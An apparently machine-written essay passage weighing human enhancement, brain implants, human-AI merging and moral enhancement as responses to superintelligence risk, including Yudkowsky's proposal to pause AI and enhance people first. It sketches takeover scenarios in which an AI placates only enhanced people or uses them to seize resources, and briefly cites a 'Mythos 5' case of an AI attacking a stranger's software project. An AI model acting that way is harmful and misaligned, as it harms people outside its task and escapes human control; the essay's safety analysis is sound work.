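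AI may speed up enhancement too. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its users' brain activity, which cut recalibration time for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reasonably considers such everyday reliability a more important stage than showing that an implant can work. Merge Labs also plans to use AI to speed up its research. Even with faster research, though, children would still take years to grow up, and doctors would still need to watch patients for years to see whether an implant was safe. An AI that could solve these problems quickly might already be close to superintelligence, and people would have to trust it to redesign their brains.

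In *The Merge*, Altman wrote that the change would probably come sooner than most people thought. By June 2025 he was writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar. A slow merge might give society time to adapt, but it would not protect anyone from an AI that became powerful first.

### Whose side enhanced people would take

Even if some people became strong enough to matter to a superintelligence, they might use their strength for themselves. To avoid a fight, the AI would only have to satisfy the people who could hurt it, and satisfying a million enhanced people would take far fewer resources than satisfying eight billion ordinary ones. If AIs had a use for other people's land and energy, the enhanced people could even gain by helping the AIs take them.

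Enhanced humans might also not be independent. A person whose memory or reasoning relied on an implant would depend on whoever supplied its software. If the supplier was an AI company, or eventually the AI itself, the person would have a strong reason not to offend it. An emulated person would be even more vulnerable, because whoever controlled the computer could pause, edit or copy them.

However, most enhanced people would have unenhanced parents, friends and children, and few would want to see them killed. These ties could protect people in general, at least for the first generation. But Hall's account of history, in which groups treated outsiders well mainly when it benefited them, suggests that this protection could weaken as the two groups grew apart. Enhancement might also become cheap, as mobile phones did, but to help, this would have to happen before the first enhanced people and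 their AIs had settled who was in charge.

Merging has the same problem. Suppose one AI is joined so closely to 1,000 people that it values their welfare as its own. It would have a high k for them but might have none for anyone else. Humanity would be safe only if nearly everyone were joined to such an AI, or if the people who were joined to one insisted on protecting the rest.

Some critics would not count even a universal merge as a success. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's good outcome would end the human species. Altman writes that people will be the first species to design their own descendants, and that the alternative is to become a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Whether a merge would be a kind of extinction depends on how gradual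 and voluntary it was. Few people think a cochlear implant makes someone less human, and if each later step was equally welcome to the person taking it, it is hard to say at what point the species would have ended. This reasoning would not apply if people had to merge to keep their jobs or stay alive.

### Better people as teachers

Enhancement could also make people kinder. If better people built better AIs, this would raise k. Kurzweil thought the best way to give future AI the values of liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge was to foster them in society now, through education and culture, since AI would grow out of that society. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go further and propose research into moral enhancement by drugs or genetic changes as well as by upbringing.

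Persson and Savulescu start from the fact that it is usually easier to do harm than equal good. A driver can kill several people in a moment, but most drivers will never have the chance to save that many. Technology keeps increasing the harm that one person can do, while human morality still suits small groups whose members cared mainly about each other and the near future. They mostly discuss climate change and weapons of mass destruction, but their argument extends to AI. It also counts against the other forms of enhancement, because making people more intelligent without making them more moral would let the worst of them do more damage.

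No drug yet reliably makes people morally better. Oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust and bonding, once looked promising, but in some experiments it mostly made people favour their own group. The people who most need moral improvement may also be the least likely to want it, and forcing it on them would be a serious wrong.

Even morally better people might build a dangerous AI, because their values reach it only through its training, which can teach it something they did not intend. Nothing in the Mythos 5 case suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted the AI to attack a stranger's software project. Morally better developers would probably be more willing to slow down and test their models carefully, and governments run by better people would find it easier to agree on limits. Both would help, but by leading people to take special safety measures.

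### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Yudkowsky also favours human enhancement, but for a different purpose. He wants the world to stop developing superintelligence, for decades if necessary, and use the time to make some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today. They could then work out how to build superintelligence safely. He hopes they would recognise when a plan was not going to work, which he thinks today's researchers often fail to do.

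This plan avoids several problems with the optimists' claim. Enhanced people would need to be good enough at alignment research to solve a problem no one else has solved, but they would not have to match a superintelligence, because none would exist yet. Embryo selection, which is too slow to help in a race against AI, would become useful if the race stopped for 30 years.

Its weakness is that more intelligent people might also be better at building dangerous AI. If enhancement doubled the speed of research on both safety and capabilities, the world would reach the same danger sooner and no better prepared. So the pause would have to continue after the enhanced people grew up, and they would have to respect it too. Countries would have to enforce it against anyone who expected to profit from breaking it.

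The plan is a special safety measure because it includes a pause whose only purpose is to avoid the dangers of superintelligence. Companies may develop implants and embryo tests because patients and parents will pay for them, but that demand will not make AI developers wait until the children are old enough to help. Altman is much more optimistic about merging, but he also ends his essay by calling for worldwide coordination.
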